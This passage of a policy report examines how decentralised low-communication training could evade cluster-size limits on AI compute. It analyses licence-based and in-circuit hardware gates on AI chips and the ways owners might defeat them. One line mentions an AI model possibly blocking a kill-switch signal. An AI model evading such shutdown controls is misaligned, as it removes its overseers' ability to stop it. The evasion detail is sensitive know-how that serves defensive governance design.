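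Communicating less often can make the model worse, because the copies drift apart. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports this trade-off for eight copies of a model. With an exchange every 100 steps, the chips were busy 36% of the time at 100 megabits per second (Mbps) and 53% at 200 Mbps. Exchanging every 500 steps raised these figures to 74% and 85%, but perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 18.65 to 22.67.

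*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports other experiments, in which researchers at Google trained models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters using eight groups of chips. At every size, the models performed about as well on text and image tests as models trained in the ordinary way, and the method needed about one-hundredth of the bandwidth. The longest run, with 5 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, used about 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, less than 1/300 of the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>.

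Covenant-72B is much larger, with 72.7 billion parameters, and was trained using 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. It was the largest published DiLoCo run as of May 2026. The chips used for training spent 94.5% of their time computing, and the model matched the quality of Meta's Llama 2 70B with substantially fewer training tokens.

Robi Rahman built a simulator to estimate what a larger run would cost a developer trying to evade regulation. The developer spreads the run over small sites, each with about the computing power of 16 H100s, and has two years to finish. The table gives the estimated hardware cost of a run equivalent to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in a single data center.

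| Bandwidth per site | Number of sites | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Mbps | 3,082 | $2.79 billion |
| 30 Mbps | 168 | $118.6 million |
| 100 Mbps | 34 | $30.7 million |
| 300 Mbps | 23 | $18.6 million |
| 1,000 Mbps | 16 | $12.9 million |

The 1 GB/s limit that BIS suggested equals 8,000 Mbps. A set of 256 H100s has 16 times the computing power of one of these sites, so the comparable limit is 500 Mbps per site, which falls between the two rows with the lowest costs. The cost rises steeply only near 10 Mbps per site, which corresponds to about 20 MB/s for a 256-chip set, or one-fiftieth of the BIS limit.

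Larger sets also make evasion easier because they have enough memory to train larger models. A small site has too little memory for a large model, so the simulated developer has to train a smaller one on more text than is efficient. With 100 Mbps per site, the 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP run produces a model only about as good as one from an efficient run of 6.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. A set of 256 H100s has 16 times the memory of a 16-chip site, enough to train a model of about 1.4 trillion parameters.

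The simulator's estimates for thousands of sites are uncertain because they extrapolate from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, but a developer with 256-chip sets would need far fewer copies. At 40% of peak speed, a set of 256 H100s performs about 6.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in two years. Sixteen sets could reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP if connecting them did not reduce efficiency, and somewhat more sets could make up for the lost efficiency. No published run has combined this many copies with a model of that size, but the evidence suggests that a 1 GB/s limit would raise the cost of a large run without preventing it.

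An agreement that relied on cluster size would then also have to cover small clusters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of 100,000 H100s divided among 20 data centers and warns that the monitoring could become very invasive. The same chips would make up 391 clusters if divided into sets of 256.

The delay of a few seconds that Petrie and Aarne suggest for parallel runs would also do little to slow low-communication training. The computers training INTELLECT-1 over the internet exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, so a five-second delay would have lengthened each cycle by about 0.2%. A delay of months would still work, but only if the allowance for unexplained data were very small. One compressed update for Covenant-72B would take up about 1 GB, assuming two bytes per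 parameter before compression. A chatbot receives that much data in a million 1-kilobyte prompts.

Operation counting does not depend on how often the chips communicate. Each update carries its log even when updates are rare, so the total remains correct as long as every chip in the run has a working interlock. O'Gara and colleagues likewise expect decentralised training to affect limits on cluster size more than licensing, which controls each chip individually.

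### Lawful jobs that each limit would stop

Limits on size still affect lawful work, but counting operations and restricting connections affect different jobs.

| Job | Limit on counted operations | Set of 256 chips with 1 GB/s outside |
|---|---|---|
| Serving a finished model | Runs if the model's training left some of the limit unused | Runs, with a full copy of the model in each set |
| Training a small model on a large model's output | May stop, because the large model's count carries over | Runs |
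| Simulating the climate on thousands of chips | Runs until it reaches the limit | Slows severely |
| Training a very large model with approval | Stops unless the authoriser raises the limit | Slows unless the developer uses low-communication methods |

A limit on operations still allows a developer to serve a finished model, because each server adds little to the count. Suppose a developer trains a model with 99% of a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP limit and loads it onto separate servers, each with eight H100s. At 40% of peak speed, a server would take about ten years to use up the remaining 1%. A developer who used the entire limit for training could not run the model without an exemption.

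Carrying the count over causes more trouble for companies that train small models on text written by large ones. Such a company might need only 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP for its own training, but the certificate attached to the text would add the large model's entire count. If the company discarded the certificate, the text would be treated as unexplained outside data and face the three-month delay.

A fixed set would hinder scientific simulations most. A climate model divides the atmosphere into regions, and neighbouring regions have to exchange values at every time step for the physics to stay correct. Scientists can't usually run the regions separately for hundreds of steps and then average the results, as developers can with copies of an AI model. A 1 GB/s limit could therefore slow a lawful simulation spread across several sets more than it slows the training runs it was meant to prevent.

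## Issuing and checking permission to compute

Once a training run is approved, an authoriser must be able to raise the limit on the developer's chips and withdraw that permission later. The simplest way to withdraw it would be to send an "off" signal. *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026) describes such a switch for GPUs, in which a 64-byte encrypted message from a trusted outside monitor makes the GPU slow down or stop. The encryption lets the GPU reject forged messages but can't ensure that a genuine one arrives. Ma and Forzani acknowledge that an AI model or a human adversary may try to intercept or block the signal.

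An owner who wants to keep computing can block an "off" signal by unplugging the network cable. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* points out that the authoriser may not know where the chip is, and that the owner may have physically shielded it. An "off" signal can still be useful when a data center's operator wants it to arrive and distrusts only the software running on the GPUs.

A deadman's switch makes it pointless to block messages to the chip, because the chip stops unless a new permission arrives. CNAS (2024) compares this to the product licences that unlock proprietary software. Castro (2024), in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject "Kill Switches" For AI*, gives the example of an Indian company that buys 10,000 NVIDIA GPUs and resells them to a Chinese firm. NVIDIA or the US government could then make the GPUs useless by refusing to issue more licences. The authoriser would have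 to learn of the resale but would not have to find the chips.

### From licence to halt

The most detailed public description of a licence protocol for existing chips is the 2024 firmware design by Petrie. It exists only on paper.

The licence is a small file with three entries: a number of clock cycles, the ID of the chip that may use them, and the licence's own number. The authoriser signs the file with a private key. The chip then handles it as follows:

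1. At start-up, secure boot checks the firmware. The firmware contains the authoriser's public key, so the same check protects that key from replacement.
2. The firmware looks for a licence in memory that keeps its contents when the power is off. It checks the authoriser's signature, compares the chip ID with its own, and confirms that the allowance is reasonable (not negative, for example). The licence's number must also be higher than that of any licence the chip has already used.
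3. If no licence passes these checks, the chip sends an error message requesting one and refuses to compute.
4. If a licence passes, the chip records its number as used and then adds its clock cycles to a meter.
5. The meter counts down as the chip runs.
6. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence, as in step 2.

The chip ID stops an owner from using one licence on thousands of chips, and the licence number stops repeated use on the same chip. In step 4, the chip records the licence before adding the cycles. Otherwise, an owner who disrupted the recording could use the allowance and then load the same licence again.

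To avoid interrupting a long job, Petrie suggests storing several licences on the chip so that a new one takes over when the meter runs out. The chip has to use them in order, since loading licence 12 makes licence 11 permanently invalid.

Petrie's example licence is for 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles. For a licence of *N* cycles on a chip running at *f* cycles per second, the running time is

*T* = *N*/*f* = 10<sup>15</sup> / (1.7 × 10<sup>9</sup>) ≈ 588,000 seconds, or about 6.8 days,

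at a clock speed of 1.7 gigahertz (GHz). At half that speed, the licence would last twice as long. It therefore limits how much the chip runs but does not set a calendar date on which permission ends, and an unused licence never goes out of date. An expiry date would require a clock that the owner could not set back.

Switching the chip off erases the meter's count, so the owner loses whatever remains of the current licence. To preserve the remainder, the chip would need memory that it can rewrite but the owner cannot.

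### Stored numbers and fresh requests

The owner could defeat this protocol by erasing the chip's record of used licences. Standard flash memory would be a poor place for the record because it is usually easy to rewrite from outside. Having the chip sign the record would not help, since the owner could copy the signed record before using a licence and restore it afterwards.

Petrie prefers eFuse memory, which consists of tiny links that a chip can burn but not repair. Rollback protection already needs memory that can only change in one direction. NVIDIA's product brief for the H100 NVL lists rollback protection, so Petrie infers that this GPU has some suitable memory. NVIDIA has not said how much of it is unused, but Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of spare bits.

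If the chip burns one bit for each licence, the number of burned bits equals the number of the last licence used. An ordinary binary counter would need fewer bits, but it has to turn ones back into zeros as it counts, which burned links do not allow. The number of spare bits therefore limits how many licences the chip can ever accept. To cover five years (1,826 days), a chip with 100 spare bits would need licences lasting about 18 days, or 2.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles at 1.7 GHz. With ten bits, each licence would have to last six months. Designers of a new chip could include more memory, and *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* estimates that 2,000 bits would be enough for daily licences over five years.

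Restarts use up bits too, because each one discards the current licence. Suppose an owner restarts a chip once a month for maintenance, which takes 60 licences over five years. If each licence lasted less than a month, the chip would need at least two between restarts, or 120 in total, but it has only 100 bits. Its licences would therefore have to last a full month instead of 18 days.

A chip without enough secure memory could instead request permission with a fresh nonce whenever it starts or its allowance runs out, so it wouldn't need a permanent record of old licences. The nonce must be long enough that it almost never repeats. Even if authorisers had issued 36 trillion licences, a random 128-bit nonce would have about a 10<sup>−25</sup> chance of matching the nonce in any of them. This protection fails if the owner can force the random number generator to repeat an earlier output.

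Nonces make the chip more dependent on communication with the authoriser. With stored numbers, an owner can email the authoriser a list of chip IDs and receive licences for several months. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that owners could bring the licences on physical media to chips without an internet connection. With nonces, someone would have to carry requests out from those chips and licences back after every restart. If a power cut restarted a cluster of 16,384 chips, the owner would need 16,384 new licences before the whole cluster could resume.

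A nonce also does not identify the chip that generated it. An owner with permission for 1,000 chips could submit requests from 1,000 smuggled ones instead. The authoriser could detect this only if each chip signed its requests with its own private key, which attackers could try to extract. Without such keys, the authoriser could only limit how many licences each owner receives.

### How long a licence should last

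A chip can't distinguish an authoriser's refusal from a broken cable, since no licence arrives in either case. Any reserve of running time that protects a lawful owner during an outage therefore also lets an unlawful owner keep computing after a refusal.

Suppose each licence lasts for a time *L* and the owner obtains the next one when half of the current licence remains. The chip always has at least *L*/2 of running time left, so it is sure to keep running through a licensing outage of up to that length. Just after a renewal it has 3*L*/2 left, so it can run for that long if the authoriser then stops issuing licences. The table applies this to a cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed, assuming that the owner renewed every licence just before the authoriser stopped issuing them.

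| Licence length | Outage that every chip survives | Longest operation after a refusal | Computation by 100,000 H100s in that time | Renewals per day for a million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 3 hours | 9 hours | 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 4,000,000 |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 36 hours | 5.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 1,000,000 |
| 6.8 days | 3.4 days | 10.2 days | 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 147,000 |
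| 18 days | 9 days | 27 days | 9.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 56,000 |
| 90 days | 45 days | 135 days | 4.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 11,000 |

A cluster of this size takes about three days to perform 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the EU's threshold. With the 10<sup>15</sup>-cycle licence in Petrie's example, the cluster's owner could start and finish such a run after the authoriser had refused further permission. The 18-day licences that 100 spare bits allow would let the owner come close to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Long licences are better suited to making smuggled chips useless over months than to stopping a dangerous run in progress.

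Short licences create more work for the authoriser. A million renewals a day is about 12 per second, which signing servers could handle, but people could not review each one. Petrie suggests signing requests from pre-authorised chips immediately, so that officials would decide only which owners and chips belong on the approved list. He would let manufacturers distribute the signed licences from their existing servers. O'Gara and colleagues list as open questions how large an allowance each licence should give and how to run such a scheme for hundreds of thousands of chips.

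A licence's length need not be fixed. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a related control with an adjustable interval. A separate "guarantee processor" that monitors the accelerator would block it unless the owner installed firmware updates regularly, for example every three months. The authoriser could shorten the interval when the risk increased. Licences could work the same way, but issuing shorter ones would not cancel those that owners already had. After a switch from 90-day to one-day licences, some chips could run for another 135 days before needing a new licence.

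### Slowing the chip instead of halting it

In Petrie's design, a chip without a licence does no work. RAND's design instead falls back to 1% of performance, so an owner could still save a checkpoint, diagnose the fault and request a new licence on the same machine.

The reduced speed nearly halts a single chip: a job that normally takes a day would take more than three months. But a large cluster would still have substantial capacity. At 1% of their performance, 100,000 H100s could do as much work as 1,000 at full speed, if the slower chips worked together equally well. They would perform 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in about 290 days. The owner would have to power all 100,000 chips during that time, but would not need any licences. To prevent this, an authoriser would need to require a full halt or a lower fallback speed.

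The fallback gives less protection against outages than it seems to, because chips in a large training run work in step. If one chip doesn't receive its licence and drops to 1% of its normal speed, the others have to wait for it at every step, and the whole job slows down about a hundredfold until the operator replaces the chip or restores its licence. A service that answers users' questions would probably also become too slow to use.

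A restriction milder than a complete shutdown would keep more lawful work running. Ma and Forzani object to complete shutdown because it also disables harmless work on the same system and creates a single point of failure. The memory restrictions they simulated have several levels and take effect within 5,000 to 80,000 clock cycles, less than a tenth of a millisecond. A gate could use them to slow a chip gradually before its licence ran out, which would warn the owner in time to fix a communication fault. But the strongest restrictions they simulated slowed chips to about a fifth of normal speed. At that speed, 100,000 chips would still do the work of 20,000, so slowing chips could only be a stage before a stricter limit.

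### Approval by several signers

If a single private key signs every licence, anyone who steals it can forge licences, and one official who controls it can stop every chip. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, for example two-thirds of an approved group. This is a *k*-of-*n* rule, which requires valid signatures from at least *k* of *n* signers.

The firmware contains all *n* public keys. Each signer signs the same licence, with the same chip ID, number and allowance, and the owner collects the signatures. The chip checks each signature against the corresponding public key and counts the signers who have approved. It must count each signer only once, or one signer could approve twice. If at least *k* signers have approved, the chip accepts the licence.

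A thief needs *k* private keys to forge a licence, but if *n* − *k* + 1 signers refuse or can't respond, too few remain to issue one. The last column of the table shows how often that would happen if each signer were unavailable 1% of the time and their outages were unrelated.

| Rule | Keys needed to forge a licence | Signers needed to block all licences | Time when no licence can be issued |
|---|---|---|---|
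| 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 | 1% |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 | 3% |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.03% |
| 4 of 6 | 4 | 3 | 0.002% |

Requiring every signer's approval protects best against theft, but it gives each signer a veto and makes outages more common. A two-of-three rule protects better than a single signer against both theft and outages. The outage figures are optimistic, though, because signers who use the same network or belong to the same political alliance could become unavailable together.

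Ansari considers multiparty approval of training runs speculative. Nobody has built a prototype, and one open question is what to do when a signer does not respond. Treating silence as consent after a deadline would have the same flaw as the "off" signal, because the owner could keep the request from reaching a signer who would have refused. Silence therefore has to count as refusal, and the rule has to allow approval even when a few signers do not respond.

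Anyone who steals the manufacturer's firmware key can sign firmware that never checks for licences, and Petrie warns that an employee could also insert a backdoor. A *k*-of-*n* rule for licences therefore gives little protection unless firmware releases also need several signatures. Petrie and colleagues consider options for who controls the rules on the guarantee processor, ranging from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. Choosing the signers is a political decision because it determines who may shut down whose computers.

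### Failures of the licence system

Stockpiling could remain hidden until the authoriser tried to stop a chip. An owner who had saved 52 of the 6.8-day licences could keep the chip running for almost another year. To reveal stockpiles earlier, Petrie would have the authoriser issue new licences only after attestation that the chip had used its previous ones. The authoriser could compare the last number it issued with the last number the chip reported, though manufacturers might have to add that number to the chip's attestation report. Nonces prevent owners from saving licences for future requests. But if a chip adds each new allowance to its meter, an owner could still build up running time by making many requests in a row, unless the authoriser limited requests or the chip had a maximum meter reading.

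If an authoriser lost its only private key, it would notice when it next tried to sign a licence. Each chip would keep working until its allowance ran out. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places and using specialised devices to store and use the keys. A *k*-of-*n* rule also helps, because licences can still be signed if at least *k* signers remain. In Petrie's firmware design, the manufacturer could recover from a complete loss by releasing firmware with a new public key. If the public key were fixed in the chip's circuits, this would be impossible and every affected chip would be permanently disabled.

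A stolen key would be harder to notice, because a chip can't distinguish a licence forged with it from a real one. The authoriser might find out if a chip reported a licence number that the authoriser had never issued, or if inspectors found a chip still working after its real licence had run out. Using different keys for different batches of chips would limit the damage. With a million chips in 20 equal batches, one stolen key would unlock at most 50,000.

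After a theft, the manufacturer could replace the public key through a firmware update with rollback protection. But a thief who never installed the update could keep using the stolen key. The regular updates that Petrie and colleagues propose would limit how long this could continue. With a three-month interval, the guarantee processor would block chips that still had the old firmware, so the stolen key would be useful for at most about three months.

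A communication failure would show up as unanswered requests and falling allowances across a whole site or region. The design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* relies on licences that last for days, which gives operators time to use another channel, such as a satellite link or a storage device carried by hand. A failure of the authoriser's servers would affect every chip that depended on them, so an attacker who wanted to disable a country's AI chips might target those servers. Long licences and several independent signers would make such an attack harder to sustain.

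A faulty meter can harm either the owner or the authoriser. If it counts too fast, a licence for 10<sup>15</sup> cycles runs out in less than 6.8 days at 1.7 GHz, which the owner can detect with an ordinary clock. If it counts too slowly, the chip gets extra computing time, and the authoriser may notice only that the chip requests licences less often than similar chips. The owner might cause this by tampering with the wires that carry the clock signal. Petrie suggests comparing several meters, such as meters for different clocks on the chip. O'Gara and colleagues list other quantities that a chip could measure, including energy use, arithmetic operations and data transfers. A chip that drew full power while its cycle counter barely moved would fail such a comparison.

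Petrie argues that the comparison can deter tampering only if a failure has a destructive consequence, such as cancelling the rest of the current licence. A lawful owner would then lose up to a full licence to an innocent sensor fault, and a persistent fault would cancel each replacement as well. The chip also has to compare its meter with the allowance often enough to stop on time. Petrie would tie that check to an operation that the chip performs frequently and that the owner can't easily disable. He leaves the engineers who adapt the design to a particular chip to choose the operation and protect the halting mechanism.

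## Building the gate into the chip's circuits

A firmware gate protects the whole chip with a few parts, such as the code that checks licences and the memory that records used ones. An owner who defeats one of them with a physical attack can run the chip without permission. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* therefore proposes building thousands of copies of the check into the accelerator's circuits. The design has not been built.

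### Inside a security block

Each security block is a small circuit with four parts:

- a random number generator, which produces a 128-bit nonce
- a signature checker, with the authoriser's public key fixed in its layout
- a counter that holds the block's remaining allowance
- a piece of "essential logic", which performs a function the rest of the chip needs.

The random numbers come from a ring oscillator, a loop of logic gates whose output flips back and forth with slightly irregular timing. Petrie cites a version that needs only 70 transistors.

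The counter works like the meter in Petrie's firmware design, except that instead of clock cycles it counts the operations the block authorises. Blocks in busy parts of the chip would therefore run out sooner than those in quiet parts, so the owner would have to renew the licences before the busiest block ran out.

A microcontroller on the chip collects the nonces and returns the licences to the right blocks. It could be one of the small RISC-V processors that NVIDIA's chips already contain. It needs little protection, because an owner who took control of it could only delay or corrupt the messages, and a block without a valid licence stops. The blocks also contain no secrets to steal.

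### Choosing the function to withhold

The withheld function should be simple, but the chip must be unable to do useful work without it. Petrie suggests addition, or a switch that routes data around the chip. In the simplest version, the switch reads the first bit of a data packet's address and sends the packet left for a 0 or right for a 1.

Petrie puts the function's transistors inside the block, right beside the ones that check permission, so an attacker who tried to alter the check would risk destroying the function as well. If the block instead sent an "allowed" signal to a circuit elsewhere, an attacker could cut the wire and supply that signal himself.

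The owner might also write software that avoids the blocked circuits. For example, if the blocks controlled addition in only one type of arithmetic unit, the software might use another type. Petrie proposes auditing the chip's layout to confirm that several blocks control every route for computation and data.

The chip's clock speed restricts where the blocks can go. At 1.7 GHz, a signal has about 0.6 nanoseconds to pass through each stage of a circuit, and a delay in the slowest stage would slow the whole chip. Petrie recommends placing blocks where signals arrive with time to spare. This could conflict with the need to control every route, because the arithmetic units that matter most for training probably have little time to spare.

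The placement of the blocks also determines what an attacker gains by defeating only some of them. A GPU contains many nearly identical cores. If each block controlled a single core, an attacker who unlocked half the cores would have a chip that ran at about half speed. Placing the blocks on routes that all the cores share would prevent this, but a fault in one block could then disable the whole chip.

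### Many blocks against one attacker

When a chip has thousands of separate blocks, an attacker has to defeat nearly all of them without damaging the chip, whereas he usually needs to find only one hole in a computer system's defenses. If he defeats each block with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, his chance of defeating all *n* blocks is *p*<sup>n</sup>. With a 99.9% success rate and 10,000 blocks, that chance is about 1 in 22,000. Even at 99.99%, he would unlock only about 37% of the chips he tried.

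This calculation applies to attacks on individual blocks, such as editing their circuits or disturbing their power at the moment of a check, but not to weaknesses that all the blocks share. A single design error could be copied into 10,000 blocks, and someone who stole the authoriser's private key could sign licences for all of them. Petrie therefore suggests using several physical layouts and several signature methods on the same chip.

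Spreading the blocks out also leaves them more exposed. Ansari notes that no single tamper-proof boundary surrounds them, whereas a separate guarantee processor can sit inside one enclosure. That processor is easier to protect physically, but an attacker can bypass the whole gate by defeating it alone.

### The area estimate

Petrie bases the size of a block on its signature checker, which he puts at about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, this gives 36,000 transistors, which he rounds up to 40,000 for the whole block. An NVIDIA H100 has 80 billion transistors, so the share taken by 10,000 blocks is

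10,000 × 40,000 / 80,000,000,000 = 0.5%.

The arithmetic is correct, but the 9,000 gates don't cover a complete signature check. The figure comes from *A Hardware Processor Supporting Elliptic Curve Cryptography for Less than 9 kGEs*, which describes an 8,958-gate processor that performs point multiplication, the main mathematical step in the type of signature Petrie uses. A related paper, *Exploring the Design Space of Prime Field vs. Binary Field ECC-Hardware Implementations* (Wenger and Hutter, 2011), describes two processors designed for the complete check. The table converts their gate counts the same way as Petrie's.

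| Circuit in each block | Logic gates | Transistors | Share of an H100 for 10,000 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrie's estimate | about 9,000 | 40,000 | 0.50% |
| Point multiplication only | 8,958 | 35,832 | 0.45% |
| Complete check, smaller design | 15,747 | 62,988 | 0.79% |
| Complete check, larger design | 16,618 | 66,472 | 0.83% |

The complete check therefore still fits within 1% of the chip. These designs use keys of about 192 bits and an old hash function, SHA-1, so a new accelerator would need stronger cryptography. If that doubled the size of the larger design, 10,000 blocks would take up about 1.7% of the chip.

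Power consumption would not be a serious obstacle either. Wenger and Hutter's smaller design uses about 57 microjoules per check in simulation. Each renewal of 10,000 blocks would take about 0.6 joules, which a 700-watt GPU consumes in less than a millisecond.

The estimate leaves out several difficulties that don't depend on the number of transistors. Wires would have to carry nonces and licences to and from thousands of places and connect each withheld function to the circuits that use it. These wires would compete for space with the accelerator's own wiring, and designers would have to recheck the chip's timing around each block. Petrie acknowledges that the blocks could complicate the physical design.

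Factory testing creates a security problem. Manufacturers commonly link a chip's storage elements into chains so that test equipment can read and set their values. An owner who gained access to such a chain could write a huge allowance into every counter. Keeping the counters out of the chain would prevent this but make faulty blocks harder to find. The factory would also need licences, or a special test mode, to run the chip before sale, and a test mode could become a way to bypass the gate.

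The blocks would also reduce yield, the proportion of manufactured chips that work. Their added area would have little effect. If chips average one serious defect each, about 36.8% have none, and making each chip 0.5% larger lowers that to about 36.6%. Repair is a bigger problem, because chipmakers can switch off a faulty core and sell the rest of the GPU, but they can't do this with a faulty block on a route that every core needs. A hidden switch that bypassed the block would save the chip, but an attacker could look for it.

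Using many blocks makes them hard to attack but also hard to keep working. If one block in a million were faulty and each fault disabled its chip, 10,000 blocks per chip would disable about 1% of otherwise good chips. Blocks can also fail later. A cluster of 100,000 such chips has a billion blocks, so a daily failure rate of one in a billion per block would disable about one chip a day. Petrie expects chipmakers to control such faults with the methods they already use for other circuit components.

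### Ten thousand licences for each chip

The 36 trillion past licences in Petrie's estimate of repeated nonces come from multiplying 1,000 blocks per chip by a million chips, two licences per block per day and five years of 365 days. The correct product is

10<sup>3</sup> × 10<sup>6</sup> × 2 × 5 × 365 = 3.65 × 10<sup>12</sup>.

The printed total is ten times too large for those inputs, but would be right for the 10,000 blocks assumed in the area estimate. Dividing the correct total by the 2<sup>128</sup> possible nonces gives a chance of about 10<sup>−26</sup> with 1,000 blocks and 10<sup>−25</sup> with 10,000.

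Both chances are negligible. Suppose an attacker had 10,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each, and every block produced a new nonce each second for a year. With the larger figure, the chance that at least one nonce matched an old licence would be about 3 in 10 billion, and a match would refill only one block.

A faulty random number generator is a more realistic danger. If an owner could manipulate the generator so that only 20 of the 128 bits varied, it would have about a million possible outputs. The owner could collect licences for many of them while still permitted to, and reuse them after the authoriser refused to issue more. Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness, so that the nonce stays unpredictable as long as one of them works.

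The number of blocks matters much more for communication. Petrie estimates that each chip would send about 10 kilobytes of nonces, which at 16 bytes per nonce covers only 625 blocks. With 10,000 blocks, each chip would send 160 kilobytes, and the owner of a 16,384-chip cluster would need 164 million licences after a power cut instead of 16,384.

At two licences per block per day, a million chips with 10,000 blocks each would need about 231,000 signatures a second. The authoriser could reduce this with a hash tree, which combines many nonces into one short fingerprint. One signature could then cover a whole chip. Each block would need about 14 extra values to confirm that its nonce was included, so the authoriser would have to send more data.

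Petrie also warns that the nonces could raise fears of data theft, especially in data centers that operators keep off the internet. A random number looks like encrypted data, so an operator inspecting the outgoing file could not tell whether a compromised chip had hidden stolen information in it.

### Alternatives to signatures and random numbers

A powerful enough quantum computer could work out the authoriser's private key from the public key and forge licences for every block that used it. Random number generators are another risk because outsiders can't easily verify that their output is unpredictable. Petrie therefore outlines three additional designs that could share a chip with the main one.

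| Block design | Secret stored in each block | Random nonce | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key signature | None | Yes | A stolen or recovered private key unlocks every block that uses it |
| Signature with a stored counter | None | No | The owner might stop the block from recording used licences |
| Shared AES key | 256 bits | Yes | The owner might extract the keys, or a thief might copy the authoriser's list |
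| Shared secret bits without cryptography | 10,000 bits | Yes | Every licence reveals part of the secret |

The design without random numbers combines the block's permanent ID with a count of the licences it has used, which gives a different nonce each time. The block stores this count in antifuses, another type of memory that can change in only one direction. Writing to them takes a high voltage, which a shared circuit might supply to several blocks. An owner who disabled that circuit could reuse a licence unless each block checked that its count had increased before adding to its allowance.

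The AES design uses a common encryption method in which the block and the authoriser share a secret key. The block sends a random nonce, and the authoriser uses the key to produce a licence that the block can check. Known quantum attacks threaten AES much less than they threaten the signatures commonly used today. But the chip contains secrets that an attacker could try to read, so Petrie gives every block a different key. For a million chips with 10,000 blocks each, the authoriser would have to protect 320 gigabytes of keys.

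Petrie's area figure for this design is wrong. He states that an AES circuit protected against side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers the key from signs such as power use, takes up 20 square micrometres on a 40-nanometre manufacturing process. That area has room for a few dozen logic gates at most, but even very small AES circuits need hundreds. His source, *A Compact AES Hardware Implementation Secure Against 1st-Order Side-Channel Attacks* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), gives its main size result as a relative figure, at least 55% less area than the best comparable design.

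*Design and Implementation of a Secure RISC-V Microprocessor* (2022) cites a protected circuit that takes up 4,900 µm² on a newer 14-nanometre process. Ten thousand copies would cover 49 square millimetres, or about 6% of an H100, though the H100's more advanced process could shrink them. Slower, more compact circuits need about 6,000 gates, or 24,000 transistors. At that size, about 33,000 copies would use 1% of an H100's transistors. Petrie's conclusion that tens of thousands of blocks could fit within 1% may therefore hold for a compact circuit, despite the mistaken figure.

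In the design without cryptography, the factory stores a list of 10,000 secret random bits in each block and gives the authoriser a copy. The block's nonce selects 50 positions in the list, and a valid licence contains the bits at those positions, so each licence reveals up to 50 bits. Petrie proposes monthly licences and allows for some restarts, giving about 100 licences over five years. Together they would reveal at most 5,000 bits.

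An attacker who knew half the bits would typically have to guess 25 of the 50 bits in a new request, which could take 2<sup>25</sup> (about 34 million) attempts. Petrie estimates that this gives about a year of protection at one attempt per second.

That estimate assumes that the attacker has to answer whatever nonce appears. If he could request new nonces freely, he could wait for an easier one. About one nonce in 2,100 would require 13 or fewer unknown bits, which he could guess in at most 8,192 attempts. At one second per nonce and one per guess, he could unlock a block in less than two hours on average. To prevent this, the block would have to keep the same nonce until it received a correct licence, or limit the number of wrong answers.

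If the chip works only if every type of block works, an attacker who breaks one method still can't use the chip. But a lawful owner also depends on every method, so a disabled voltage source, a lost list of keys or a faulty random number generator could each stop the chip, even if the other blocks had valid licences.

### Earlier research on locking chips

Engineers have studied locks inside chips since at least 2007, mainly to stop piracy by factories. A company that designs a chip often pays another company, called a foundry, to manufacture it, and the foundry could secretly make and sell extra copies. *Active Hardware Metering for Intellectual Property Protection and Security* (Alkabani and Koushanfar, 2007) proposed that every chip leave the factory locked, so that the designer could decide how many copies would work.

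One type of lock adds a large number of extra states to the chip's control circuit, which moves through a fixed set of states as the chip operates. Tiny manufacturing differences determine which state each chip starts in, and it is almost always one of the extra ones, where the chip does nothing useful. To unlock a chip, the foundry reads its starting state and sends it to the designer. Only the designer can work out the inputs that lead to normal operation, because no one else has the map of the states.

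In one example, the original circuit has 100 states and the enlarged one has about a billion (30 bits), so a chip has less than a 1 in 10 million chance of starting in a working state. Some of the added states are "black holes" with no way out. They trap the chip if a foundry tries inputs at random, and the designer could also send a chip into one remotely to disable it.

This lock would be a poor deadman's switch. After the first activation, the chip can store its unlocking inputs and use them every time it starts, so permission never expires. Remote disabling depends on an "off" signal, which the owner could block. Later work came closer to what an AI gate would need. *Microchip fingerprints used to lock out chip pirates* (2008) reports a method for checking and disabling a chip continuously while it runs. In *Active Control and Digital Rights Management of Integrated Circuit IP Cores*,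 Alkabani and Koushanfar put a separate lock in each of a chip's reusable circuit components.

Jarrod Roy, Farinaz Koushanfar and Igor Markov introduced a related system, EPIC (Ending Piracy of Integrated Circuits), in 2008. It adds gates that reverse some of the chip's internal signals unless the gates receive the right key bits. Each chip generates its own public and private keys, and the designer uses the public one to encrypt an activation message for that chip alone. But the key bits that unlock the circuit are the same in every copy, whereas a chip in Petrie's main design contains no secret that would unlock others.

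Adding gates that depend on a key is called logic locking. Many logic locking schemes proved weaker than their designers had claimed. Researchers developed an attack that compares a locked design with a working chip and uses automated reasoning to eliminate wrong keys. According to *Late Breaking Results* (2024), this attack became a standard test for new schemes.

Designers responded with locks in which a wrong key caused errors for very few inputs, so each comparison eliminated few keys. *Evaluating Structural and SAT Attack Resilience in Cryptographic Dynamic Logic Locking* (2026) explains that these locks left recognisable structures in the circuit that other attacks could use to extract the key. Such locks would also be poor gates on AI training, because a chip with the wrong key would rarely make errors and could probably still train a model.

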